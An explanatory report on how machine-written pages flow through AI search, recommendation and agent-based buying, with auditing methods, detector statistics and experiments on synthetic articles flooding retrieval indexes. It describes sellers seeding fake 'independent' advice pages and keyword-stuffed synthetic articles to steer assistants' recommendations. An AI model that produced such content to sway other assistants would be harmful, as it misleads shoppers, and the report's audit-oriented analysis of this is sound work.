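# Machine-written content in AI search, recommendation and buying: how the chain works and how each step is checked

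## The steps from generated page to automated purchase

Sellers now use language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to write web pages and product descriptions. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini search those pages, answer shoppers' questions and usually cite some of what they found. Buying agents can then choose a product and order it for a person or a firm. Because each system works from material that an earlier one produced, a purchase can in principle go through without a person writing the sales pitch or checking the payment. Purchases automated from start to finish are still a small part of commerce, but most of the earlier steps are already in wide use.

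The seller of a fictional air purifier, the Halden 3, has a language model write the product listing. The same model then writes an article, "The best air purifiers for small bedrooms", which ranks the Halden 3 first. The seller publishes the article on an advice site it runs under another name. When a shopper asks an assistant for a quiet purifier under $150, the assistant recommends the Halden 3 and cites both the listing and the article, and an agent orders one. The recommendation seems to the shopper to rest on two sources, but both came from the same company and the same model.

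### From the listing to the answer

The seller's staff start by giving the model a specification sheet and an instruction. A seller-side agent, an AI system that writes or adjusts listings, prices or offers, can do this without staff. Machine-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or largely rewrote, is so cheap that forty versions of the purifier article cost little more than one. How much of the web it now makes up is disputed. Some sellers also rewrite their pages so that assistants will cite or recommend them more often, which marketers call generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

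A page can influence an assistant's search only once it is in an index, the store of collected pages that a search system draws results from. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads the listing and the article. Indexing software strips out the layout, discards near-duplicates and records the words. Many systems also store each passage's embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

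The listing can also reach the assistant through a product feed, a structured file of names, specifications, prices and stock levels that the merchant sends to the assistant's provider. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to shopping, Fortune (2025) reported that merchants had to supply structured, detailed data if they wanted the chatbot to recommend their goods. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) named Target, Sephora and Best Buy among the retailers already connected, and merchants on the shop platform Shopify needed to do nothing, because Shopify passes their catalogues along. Since November 2026 verified businesses have also been able to edit their catalogues, prices and availability inside ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). An auditor, like anyone else, can open the purifier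 article in a browser, but a feed passes privately between the seller and the provider.

The next step is retrieval, which selects the few documents from the index that the AI system will read before answering a question. Software turns the shopper's question into one or more search queries, scores pages by shared words, closeness of embeddings or both, and copies extracts from the top few into the model's input. A page that isn't selected can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training.

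The model generates an answer from the extracts and links to some of them. Citing a page is separate from recommending a product, so an answer can cite the seller's article but recommend a rival purifier from further down the article's list, or recommend the Halden 3 based on a feed and cite no article. Providers also apply their own ranking rules. OpenAI stated in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that ChatGPT ranked products purely on relevance, without sponsorship, and gave no preference to items that shoppers could buy inside the chat. The same announcement listed in-chat buying as one factor in ranking merchants that sell the same product. By that account, in-chat buying could not move the Halden 3 above a rival purifier, but it could move one shop selling the Halden 3 above another.

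### From the answer to the order

A store has trouble telling when a visit follows an assistant's recommendation. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked consumer panel members' conversations with five assistants to their browsing at twenty large retailers. Of every 100 answers that named a specific product at a store, about two led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. Few of them clicked the assistant's link. Of the visits that followed an answer recommending a product or a store, 89% showed no sign of the link, and 54% came after a web search. The shop that stocks the Halden 3 would most likely log an ordinary search visit and never learn that an assistant had named the product.

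Both researchers work at Scrunch AI, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, and they withheld the size of the panel. The study is observational and tracked page views, not purchases. Still, its evidence linking AI answers to page views is strong. On days when shoppers opened a product page at the named store, 44% viewed a product from the AI answer they had received. When the researchers substituted a similar answer that someone else had received, the match rate fell to 1.5%. The results were nearly the same for an earlier five-month period.

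An agent can take over at this point. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines AI agents as autonomous software that acts for a human principal, the person who deploys it, and distinguishes agents that advise from agents that perform the task. A buying agent is the second kind. It opens the store's website or connects to its ordering system, selects the model and colour, fills the cart, enters the address and submits a payment credential. Some retailers, including Amazon, block such agents, as Marketplace reported in *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

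The results of the order feed back into the start of the chain. The sale raises the Halden 3 in best-seller lists. The buyer posts a review, perhaps with a model's help. Bloggers and other sellers' models write new articles that repeat what assistants recommended last month, and the seller's own model revises the listing based on what sold. Crawlers collect all of it. If the first listing contained a wrong noise rating, the error can reappear in several sources that seem to confirm it independently.

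Usually no single company can observe the whole sequence. Google and Amazon come closest, because each runs a search system, an assistant and a payment service.

| Handoff | Who controls it | What that company can see | Does a person normally look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and article go online | The seller, and any marketplace that hosts the listing | The seller has its instructions, drafts and sales; the marketplace has only the finished listing | Sometimes, though less as the catalogue grows |
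| Page or feed enters the index | The search company or assistant provider | The finished text, with no reliable record of what wrote it | Rarely |
| Retrieval for one question | The assistant provider, often using another company's index | The question, the candidate pages and the extracts | No |
| Answer, citations and recommendation | The assistant provider | The conversation and any clicks on its links | The shopper reads the answer, and the cited pages less often |
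| Visit and order | The retailer | Page views and the order, mostly without the conversation behind them | Yes, unless an agent does the shopping |
| Payment | The card network, the bank and any wallet provider | The amount, the merchant and the credential; a wallet provider may also hold a record of approval | Depends on the arrangement |
| Sales, reviews and new pages | Marketplaces, review sites and publishers | Their own part of the new material | Reviewers and some editors do |

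### Who makes the purchase

In the simplest case, a person reads the recommendation, goes to the store, looks at the Halden 3's page, perhaps compares it with another purifier, and pays. The shopper still has a chance to notice a false claim in the listing before buying.

In another arrangement, the agent fills the cart and the shopper reviews the item, price and payment card before approving the purchase. The shopper can catch a wrong quantity or a surprising total this way. The review is a weaker check on the choice of product, because the screen no longer shows the purifiers the agent passed over.

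The agent can also buy within preset limits. For example, a shopper might authorise replacement filters for up to $40, no more than once every three months, and learn of each order afterwards. The shopper has approved the rule, but nobody reviews the specific product before the agent pays for it.

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 for ChatGPT users in the United States, beginning with single items from Etsy sellers. Shoppers tapped a button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. The merchant took the payment and shipped the goods. Walmart joined that November with about 200,000 products but later ended the pilot. Those products had converted visitors into buyers at roughly a third of the rate Walmart got when people clicked through to its own site, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu,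 2026).

In March 2026 OpenAI let merchants go back to their own checkouts and shifted its focus to product discovery. It said it made the change because the first version lacked flexibility. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI staff had realised people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. Several people involved also told Modern Retail that the programme did not drive sales. Both explanations could be true, and Walmart's numbers are consistent with either. TechInformed noted that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the change, but by November EconoTimes was describing it as discontinued.

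ChatGPT Wallet, which followed on 13 November 2026, instead has an OpenAI agent shop on the merchant's site and pay with a token, a substitute card number that the card network issues for the purchase. It uses cart approval. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which leaves a record of what the user allowed. Buying within limits is still planned. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods.

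### How common each arrangement was in late 2026

People still do nearly all the buying themselves, and many do it without an assistant. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task. It also cites the consultancy Bain's analysis of Similarweb traffic data, which found that assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported in mid-November that 72% of Americans in a Bank of America survey did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. This is fairly consistent with a figure published after Cyber Week in *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), from the marketing trade publication The Agile Brand Guide, which reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI.

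Growth from this low base has been fast. On Cyber Monday, 30 November, visits to US retail sites from AI services were up 91% on the year before. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found those visits 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, compared with 17% a year earlier. Adobe didn't publish the share of total traffic that came from AI services, so these figures don't show how large the channel is. The higher conversion rate also doesn't show that assistants persuade people to buy. People who click through from a recommendation have often settled on a product already, whereas visitors from social media may only be looking.

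Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic only when the shopper clicks a link. In the panel study, Iannelli and Ai estimate that this method catches about one in five of the extra visits that follow an answer containing a recommendation. If Bain's figure also counts only link clicks, multiplying it by five would put the traffic that assistants bring to retailers below 5%. This is a rough calculation because the two figures come from different groups of shoppers. The software company Salesforce gave a much larger figure, forecasting that AI and agents would "influence" 21% of global online sales in Cyber Week, or $75.8 billion, as reported in TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). That forecast includes orders that people placed themselves after seeing an AI product recommendation, so it is not a count of orders placed by agents.

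Cart approval is a working product, but it is available to few people. At launch, OpenAI limited Wallet to adult US Pro subscribers with eligible cards, while OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) put ChatGPT's total audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Other companies' agents were also placing orders, 53% of which came from Meta's Muse, according to data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter cited in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). That share doesn't show how many orders agents placed in total, but in November Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of the retailer's sales.

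Purchases within preset limits are the hardest to count and probably the rarest. Wallet would be an example if it pays within limits the customer sets, as Wahba describes, but according to OpenAI's own announcement, every purchase requires a security check. Some early cases may not involve household goods. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gave the example of coding agents that could eventually buy extra computing services on their own, up to a limit the user sets.

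Consumers' distrust is one reason to expect the approval step to last a while. In September, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that 23% of 2,065 US consumers surveyed by Visa trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, although 72% had used an AI assistant. A larger share, 61%, trusted Visa to manage an agent's transactions, though Visa has an obvious interest in that result. The gap still suggests that part of the reluctance concerns who backs the payment, and that it could shrink even if the agents' choices got no better.

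## Measuring how much of the web is written by machines

Estimates published in 2026 put the machine-written share of the web anywhere from 7% to 50%. Much of that spread arises because some researchers counted only new articles, some counted every page in an archive, and some counted whole sites. An auditor needs a sound figure before testing the later steps. For example, a finding that 30% of a search system's results are machine-written is hard to interpret without the pool share, the fraction of machine-written documents among those the system could have chosen.

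### Sampling pages and cleaning them

No complete list of web pages exists, so most researchers sample from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Its crawler misses pages behind logins, content inside apps, product feeds and sites that block it.

A simple random sample of pages contains few from the best-known sites. To avoid this, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are. They sampled domains from every tier in each of 71 snapshots and picked pages at random within each domain. They then weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive.

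The next step is to remove the menus, footers and notices that repeat across a site, because detectors are designed for continuous prose. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) measured how much this helps when classifying whole sites. Using every English page, its classifier wrongly flagged 1.7% of human-written sites and missed 13.7% of machine-written ones. After short pages, pages without real prose and pages that mostly repeated others on the same site were dropped, those rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. Each figure is the 90th percentile of 30 trials. Some of the remaining errors came from repeated text that had not been removed, such as disclaimers on an HP shopping site. Another error was a site hosting the Bible, which detectors classify as machine-written because language models have largely memorised it.

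Cleaning also changes which pages the final number covers. Only about a fifth of the Common Crawl pages that He and Govindan collected passed all their filters. The article recommending the Halden 3 would probably pass, but the listing would not if it is a specification table with two lines of description.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Open Pangram, a free model from the detection company Pangram, works this way. Binoculars, a free detector that needs no such training, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both make mistakes, which researchers describe with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it leaves alone. The flagged share therefore mixes correct flags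 with false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 24% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96. The true share is (0.24 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 23%, where 0.04 is the false positive rate. Of every 1,000 pages, the detector flags about 209 machine-written ones and 31 human-written ones, and misses 23 machine-written ones. These errors nearly cancel here, but they often don't. If the same detector flagged only 3% of government pages, the formula would give a negative share, a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong for those pages.

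Getting the two rates right is the hard part. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, when machine-written text was rare enough to ignore. They had set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the archived pages in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Assuming a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that more than a quarter of the mixed-language pages were machine-written.

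Sensitivity is even harder to measure because nobody has a labelled set of machine-written pages from the live web. Visokay and colleagues instead used test collections, where the detector, Open Pangram, caught 72.5% of fully machine-generated English text. Including test data from the collection used to train the detector would have raised the measured sensitivity to 89.9% and lowered the final estimate by roughly a fifth. In other languages, the detector caught only 36%.

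The correction fixes the estimate of the overall share but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. In He and Govindan's example, 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 sites, a detector that missed nothing would flag all 50 machine-written ones and about 10 human-written ones, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong. On one standard test, Binoculars missed 27% of machine-written text when held to a 1% false-alarm rate. At that miss rate, about one flag in five would be wrong. A marketplace that removed listings because of a single flag would punish many honest sellers.

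### Results for pages and for whole sites

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in every language from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 11.6% in the tier of most-linked domains, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least-linked tier of small businesses, local groups and personal sites. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

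The interval is probably too narrow. The researchers used Binoculars as a second detector on pages containing English, but on real web pages its sensitivity and specificity added up to almost exactly 1, which means it flagged human-written and machine-written pages about equally often. This puts the denominator of the correction formula close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. It also depends on an assumption about how well Open Pangram detects text from newer models, since a change in its sensitivity would look much like a change in the amount of machine-written text.

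He and Govindan instead looked for sites where most of the prose is machine-generated, with little human input. They counted a site as human-written if a person wrote the text and a model polished it. They sampled 15 pages per site, scored each with Binoculars and gave the spread of scores to a simple classifier. Using many pages reduces the effect of a few misjudged ones. With only one page per site, the classifier missed 15.2% of machine-written sites, ten times as many as with 15 pages.

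The study's headline figure, that 20.9% of Common Crawl sites are mostly machine-written, covers only the 2,839 sampled sites that first appeared in the archive in early 2026. Across all 117,069 sites sampled from 2020 onwards, the share was 7.3%. The study also included 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough text to judge, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and Bing ranked them about as high as the others. None of these figures measures the machine-written share of what AI assistants cite, which also depends on what each assistant retrieves.

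All three numbers are lower bounds. In September 2026 the researchers built 67 new sites with Wix's AI website builder, and their system caught none of them. It also missed sites written with several of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models may also explain why the measured share peaked at 25.0% for sites first archived in early 2025 and then dipped. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

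The site-level approach can also reveal shared ownership, which page counts don't show. Advertising income from eighteen of the machine-written sites went to the same account. Together, these sites had more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited its articles to a single invented author. The advice site run by the Halden 3's seller could easily belong to a group like this.

### Why other studies found a third or a half

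The highest figure comes from Graphite, a search marketing firm. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles in Common Crawl and classifies 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles published before ChatGPT. The detectors also missed few AI-generated articles, but Graphite tested this on articles that models had generated in one go, so the low miss rate may not hold for AI drafts that a person then rewrote. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) noted that people now use AI to outline, draft and edit, which blurs the line between the categories.

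*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive and found that about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, for the Pew Research Center) found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. According to Pew's accompanying methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, so Pew's 35% figure describes a minority of pages that may not be typical.

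| Study | What it sampled | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
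| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Mostly generated or assisted | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites archived from 2020 to July 2026 | Most of the site's prose generated | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | Most of the site's prose generated | 20.9% |
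| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | Most of the site's prose generated | 13.6% |

The age of the pages explains much of the gap. If half of the new pages in an archive were machine-written, none of the older ones were, and new pages made up 40% of the total, then 20% of the archive would be machine-written. Axios, in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, gave Graphite's result as about half of all article-style pages, but it applies to newly published ones. Graphite's result also covers only articles, which are cheap to generate in bulk, while Visokay and colleagues' sample includes every page with enough text.

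Estimates also depend on whether a study counts pages or sites. A site with 40 human-written pages and 10 machine-written ones adds 10 to a count of machine-written pages but nothing to He and Govindan's count of sites. Edited text widens the gap, because Visokay and colleagues count a polished page as AI use but *DeGenTWeb* does not.

None of this explains why Pew's 10% is so much lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots taken a few weeks apart. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages, and adding their bilingual pages brings the average to about 28%. They excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, while Pew describes no minimum length. Those short pages and the pages that yielded no usable text together make up roughly 42% of the archive. If the same proportion of Pew's pages had too little text to flag,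 its 10% would become about 17% of the remainder, and correcting for the detector's errors would raise that to about 22%. This rough calculation closes most of the gap. The rest may come from text cleaning, since Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which keep menus and footers.

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, Visokay and colleagues and, in part, Graphite all used detectors from Pangram. A systematic error in those detectors would affect all four. Pangram also gave Visokay's team free credits, though it had no say in the research. The main results from He and Govindan don't rely on Pangram, but the detector they used misses text from the newest models. The safest approach for a new audit is to run two unrelated detectors, test both on old pages from the same sites, and report the raw flagged share next to the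 corrected one.

### Product listings and reviews

Product listings seem to contain far less machine-written text than articles, although the evidence comes from one marketplace. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) reports that Pangram's commercial detector flagged under 4% of 2,256 Etsy listings created after ChatGPT's release as mostly AI-written, and none of 2,295 earlier ones. The researchers picked listings across the range of a score for how much usable information the text gives a model, instead of taking a simple random sample. The flagged share barely changed along that range, so the sampling probably made little difference. Etsy sellers often make their own goods and may write their own descriptions, so the share could be very different for a large retailer that fills its catalogue from specification sheets. The figure also leaves out listings that are only partly AI-written, such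 as one where a model rewrote one paragraph out of three.

Reviews are too short for most of the web studies to cover. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Pangram describes running its own detector on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling products and flagging 909 of them. Pangram sells detection, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, though 3% is hardly alarming. More surprisingly, Pangram reports that 93% of the flagged reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Some of those may be from real buyers who asked a chatbot to tidy up what they wrote, and a detector can't distinguish them from paid fakes.

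Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied AI's effect on Trustpilot without using detectors. They used 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 to compare the days just before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. They also compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones. In the seven days after these events, the unverified reviews shifted towards one star and away from five, relative to the verified ones. New models drove the effect more than price cuts did. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that firms were using AI to attack competitors, but Trustpilot's filters may just be better at removing fake praise. Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake.

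The design shows that something changed when better models arrived, but Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure the share of reviews that are machine-written. It also treats verified reviews as mostly unaffected by AI. If Trustpilot's verified reviews contain machine-written text, as Amazon's appear to, the comparison would understate the effect.

### Watermarks, labels and the rule on fake reviews

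Models could instead mark text as they generate it. In one common kind of watermark, software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model more likely to choose words from one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text are favoured ones. If a 200-word passage contains 140 of them, the count is more than five standard deviations above the expected 100, and anyone with the key can be almost certain that the watermarked model wrote the passage.

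This mark survives copying and light editing because it is in the words themselves, but paraphrasing can weaken it. If a second model paraphrases the passage and only a quarter of the original excess remains, the count of favoured words drops to 110. That is 1.4 standard deviations above chance, which unmarked text reaches quite often. Short text is hard to check even when nobody has tampered with it. A 50-word product description with the same 70% of favoured words is only 2.8 standard deviations above chance, and using that as the threshold for a million human-written descriptions would raise a couple of thousand false alarms. Sellers can also use a model that adds no watermark. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that legal mandates based on them will be adequate.

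Provenance metadata is a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and what tools changed it. Software attaches it to the file under standards such as C2PA, and tampering with the file breaks the signature. But the record is lost when someone pastes the text into a web page or when indexing software keeps only the words. Dolezal and colleagues suggest instead using signatures to let people prove their involvement in a text, though a person could still sign something a model wrote.

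Article 50 of the EU AI Act creates two duties. Companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible, except for tools that only assist with standard editing. Those who publish machine-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under this second duty, a listing for an air purifier would probably need no visible label. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking duty, so an auditor should check the amended text for the date that applies to a given system.

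Even a reliable label shows only how the text was produced, not whether the Halden 3's noise rating is correct or whether anyone at the company checked it. A person can copy a wrong number from a specification sheet as easily as a model can. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether factual errors became more common in months when more of the new pages were machine-written, and found no significant link. The test used only 33 monthly samples, so it could have missed a modest effect, and because the samples were of general web pages, it provides little evidence about product claims.

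In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the buying and selling of fake reviews, as ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reported. The rule covers reviews attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product, whether a person or a model wrote them. A customer who uses a chatbot to help describe a real purchase doesn't break the rule. The rule also forbids a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent, which is what the seller of the Halden 3 does with its advice site.

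The Federal Trade Commission has found it harder to act against the makers of writing tools. It sued the company behind Rytr, an AI writing tool, alleging that some subscribers had used the tool to produce hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for businesses such as garage door repairers and sellers of replica handbags. The commission later won a consent order against the company but set it aside in December 2025.

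## Checking what search indexes admit and retrieve

Once the article praising the Halden 3 is online, a search company's software either adds the page to its index or leaves it out. If the page is indexed, the software ranks it against other stored pages when a shopper asks about purifiers. Both steps can raise or lower the share of machine-written text, so an auditor can't use its share of the pool alone to determine how much of it assistants read.

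### Getting into the index

Google divides its search process into crawling, indexing and serving, and doesn't guarantee that a page will get through any of them. During indexing, its software groups pages that are nearly the same and picks one, the canonical page, to represent the group. But software that looks for shared wording could miss paraphrases. If the seller's model writes forty purifier articles in different words, they could all stay in the index, leaving the spam filters to catch them.

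OpenAI gives site owners much of the control over whether ChatGPT search uses their pages. According to the FAQ in OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, any public website can appear in ChatGPT search, but owners who want ChatGPT to summarise their pages should avoid blocking its crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Owners allow or block the crawler in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and OpenAI says its systems take about a day to adjust to a change.

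Site owners can use Google's Search Console or Bing's Webmaster Tools to check whether their pages are indexed. Anyone else has to search for an exact sentence from the page. If nothing comes up, the page may be missing from the index, or it may be indexed but rank too low to appear.

### How a search system ranks pages

BM25, an old method still in wide use, matches keywords. Each word of the query that appears on a page adds to the page's score. For a page of average length, with a common setting, the amount is:

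contribution = rarity of the word × count × 2.2 / (count + 1.2)

One mention of "purifier" adds 1.0 times the word's rarity value to the score, two mentions add 1.4 times, and ten add only 2.0 times. Repeating a word therefore adds little, and a writer gains more by including many different search terms, which language models do easily.

Embedding-based retrieval instead scores each passage by how closely its embedding aligns with the question's, so a page with the phrase "silent nights" can match a search for a quiet purifier. Developers often train embedding models on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant.

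A language model can also rerank the results by reading the question alongside the candidate pages. This is too slow and takes too much computation for a whole index, so a faster method usually draws up a shortlist first. Commercial search engines add other signals. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) lists relevance first, then quality and credibility (including the kinds of sites that link to a page), user engagement and freshness.

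### Adding machine-written pages step by step

An auditor with access to a retriever can test it on a copy of its index. The auditor adds machine-written documents in stages, runs the same set of questions at each stage and records three numbers: the pool share (the machine-written fraction of the documents in the index), the exposure share (the machine-written fraction of those retrieved) and the citation share (the machine-written fraction of those cited in the answer). If authorship does not affect the ranking, and the new documents answer the questions as well as the old ones, the exposure share should stay close to the pool share.

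Yu, Kim and Kim (*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, 2026) ran this test at NAVER, a South Korean search company. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries with human-written answers, and used Google to find ten web documents for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote twenty new articles per question by combining random selections of those ten documents. The researchers told it to act as a search optimisation specialist and include rare keywords from the originals.

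The researchers added one synthetic article per question in each of twenty rounds. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the documents, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from the top ten. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer matched the human-written one. Each cell below gives the result for BM25 ranking, then for GPT-5-nano ranking.

| Synthetic articles added | Pool share | Exposure share | Citation share | Correct answers |
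|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

Five synthetic articles can fill at most half of the ten places, so BM25's exposure share of 43% means that it retrieved 4.3 of the five on average. With ten articles of each kind, the synthetic ones filled 68% of the places with BM25 and 76% with the language model. Yu and colleagues write that the language model's exposure share stayed above BM25's throughout, but their table shows BM25's share one percentage point higher in the last round.

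Some of that advantage came from the synthetic articles being more accurate. GPT-5-mini judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals, probably because each one drew on several originals. A ranker that was good at finding answers would therefore have retrieved more synthetic articles whatever their style. The experiment shows how quickly such articles can take over the results, but not that rankers favour machine-written text as such.

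Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on whether the final answer is right. The synthetic articles took their facts from the originals, so replacing an original with a synthetic version usually didn't change the answer. By the last round, eight out of ten articles BM25 retrieved were synthetic, but accuracy had moved by half a point, so an auditor tracking only accuracy would have missed the shift.

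All twenty articles on a question also derive from the same ten pages, so an answer that cites three of the articles may be repeating a single mistake. The answering model may also have been able to answer many of the questions from its training alone. Yu and colleagues don't report how it performed without documents, a baseline that any audit of this kind should include.

### When the added pages are false

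In a second scenario, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. When these articles made up 50% of the pool, BM25 gave them 24% of the places, and at 67% it gave them 19%. The language-model ranker kept them below 0.1% throughout. Even when BM25 retrieved them, the answering model almost never cited them.

Accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the false articles. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a sampling error of about three points either way. The researchers asked the same questions in every round, so a question-by-question comparison could show whether the drop is real, but they report only the totals.

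It is also unclear whether the language model was screening out articles because they were false. The false articles were written from scratch, without the originals' keywords, so they may have matched the questions less well. GPT-5-mini still judged 38% of them correct. A dishonest seller would be more likely to copy a good purifier review and change only the noise rating, and the experiment didn't test whether either ranker would catch that.

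The setting was also far simpler than a live search engine. One small model wrote the articles, ranked them and answered the questions, so any tendency to favour its own text could have raised the exposure share. Each question had at most thirty candidate documents, and no new human-written pages were added during the test. The study counted all the originals as human-written. He and Govindan found that 13.6% of sites in Bing's how-to results were mostly machine-written, which suggests that some of the originals were too.

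### Whether retrievers favour machine-written text

Testing for source bias requires pairs of passages that say the same thing. In 2024, Dai and colleagues compared passages with rewrites by the language model Llama 2 and reported that embedding-based retrievers generally ranked the rewrites higher. Two papers from 2026 trace this bias to how developers train the retrievers.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers, then pointed out that all four had learned from MS MARCO. They went on to test models before and after that training. Their measure is the gap between how well a retriever finds the human-written versions and how well it finds the machine-written ones, as a percentage of the average of the two. A positive number favours human-written text. (The formula printed in the paper would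 halve these figures, but the results follow the definition given here.)

On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever scored +19.9 before training on MS MARCO and −25.5 after it. The choice of training text could move the score much further in either direction. On Natural Questions, a set of search questions, Contriever scored +96.4 after training on the set's human-written passages and −49.7 after training on machine-written versions of them.

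Results for the other models were less consistent. After MS MARCO training, seven of eight combinations of model and dataset favoured machine-written text at the top rank. But three of the eight had moved towards human-written text, including one whose score went from −95.6 to +7.4, so the paper's claim of a consistent shift towards machine-written text is too strong. Some of the large percentages also rest on very few questions. A score of −75.9 came from a model that ranked the right machine-written passage first for about 20 of 300 questions and the right human-written one for about nine.

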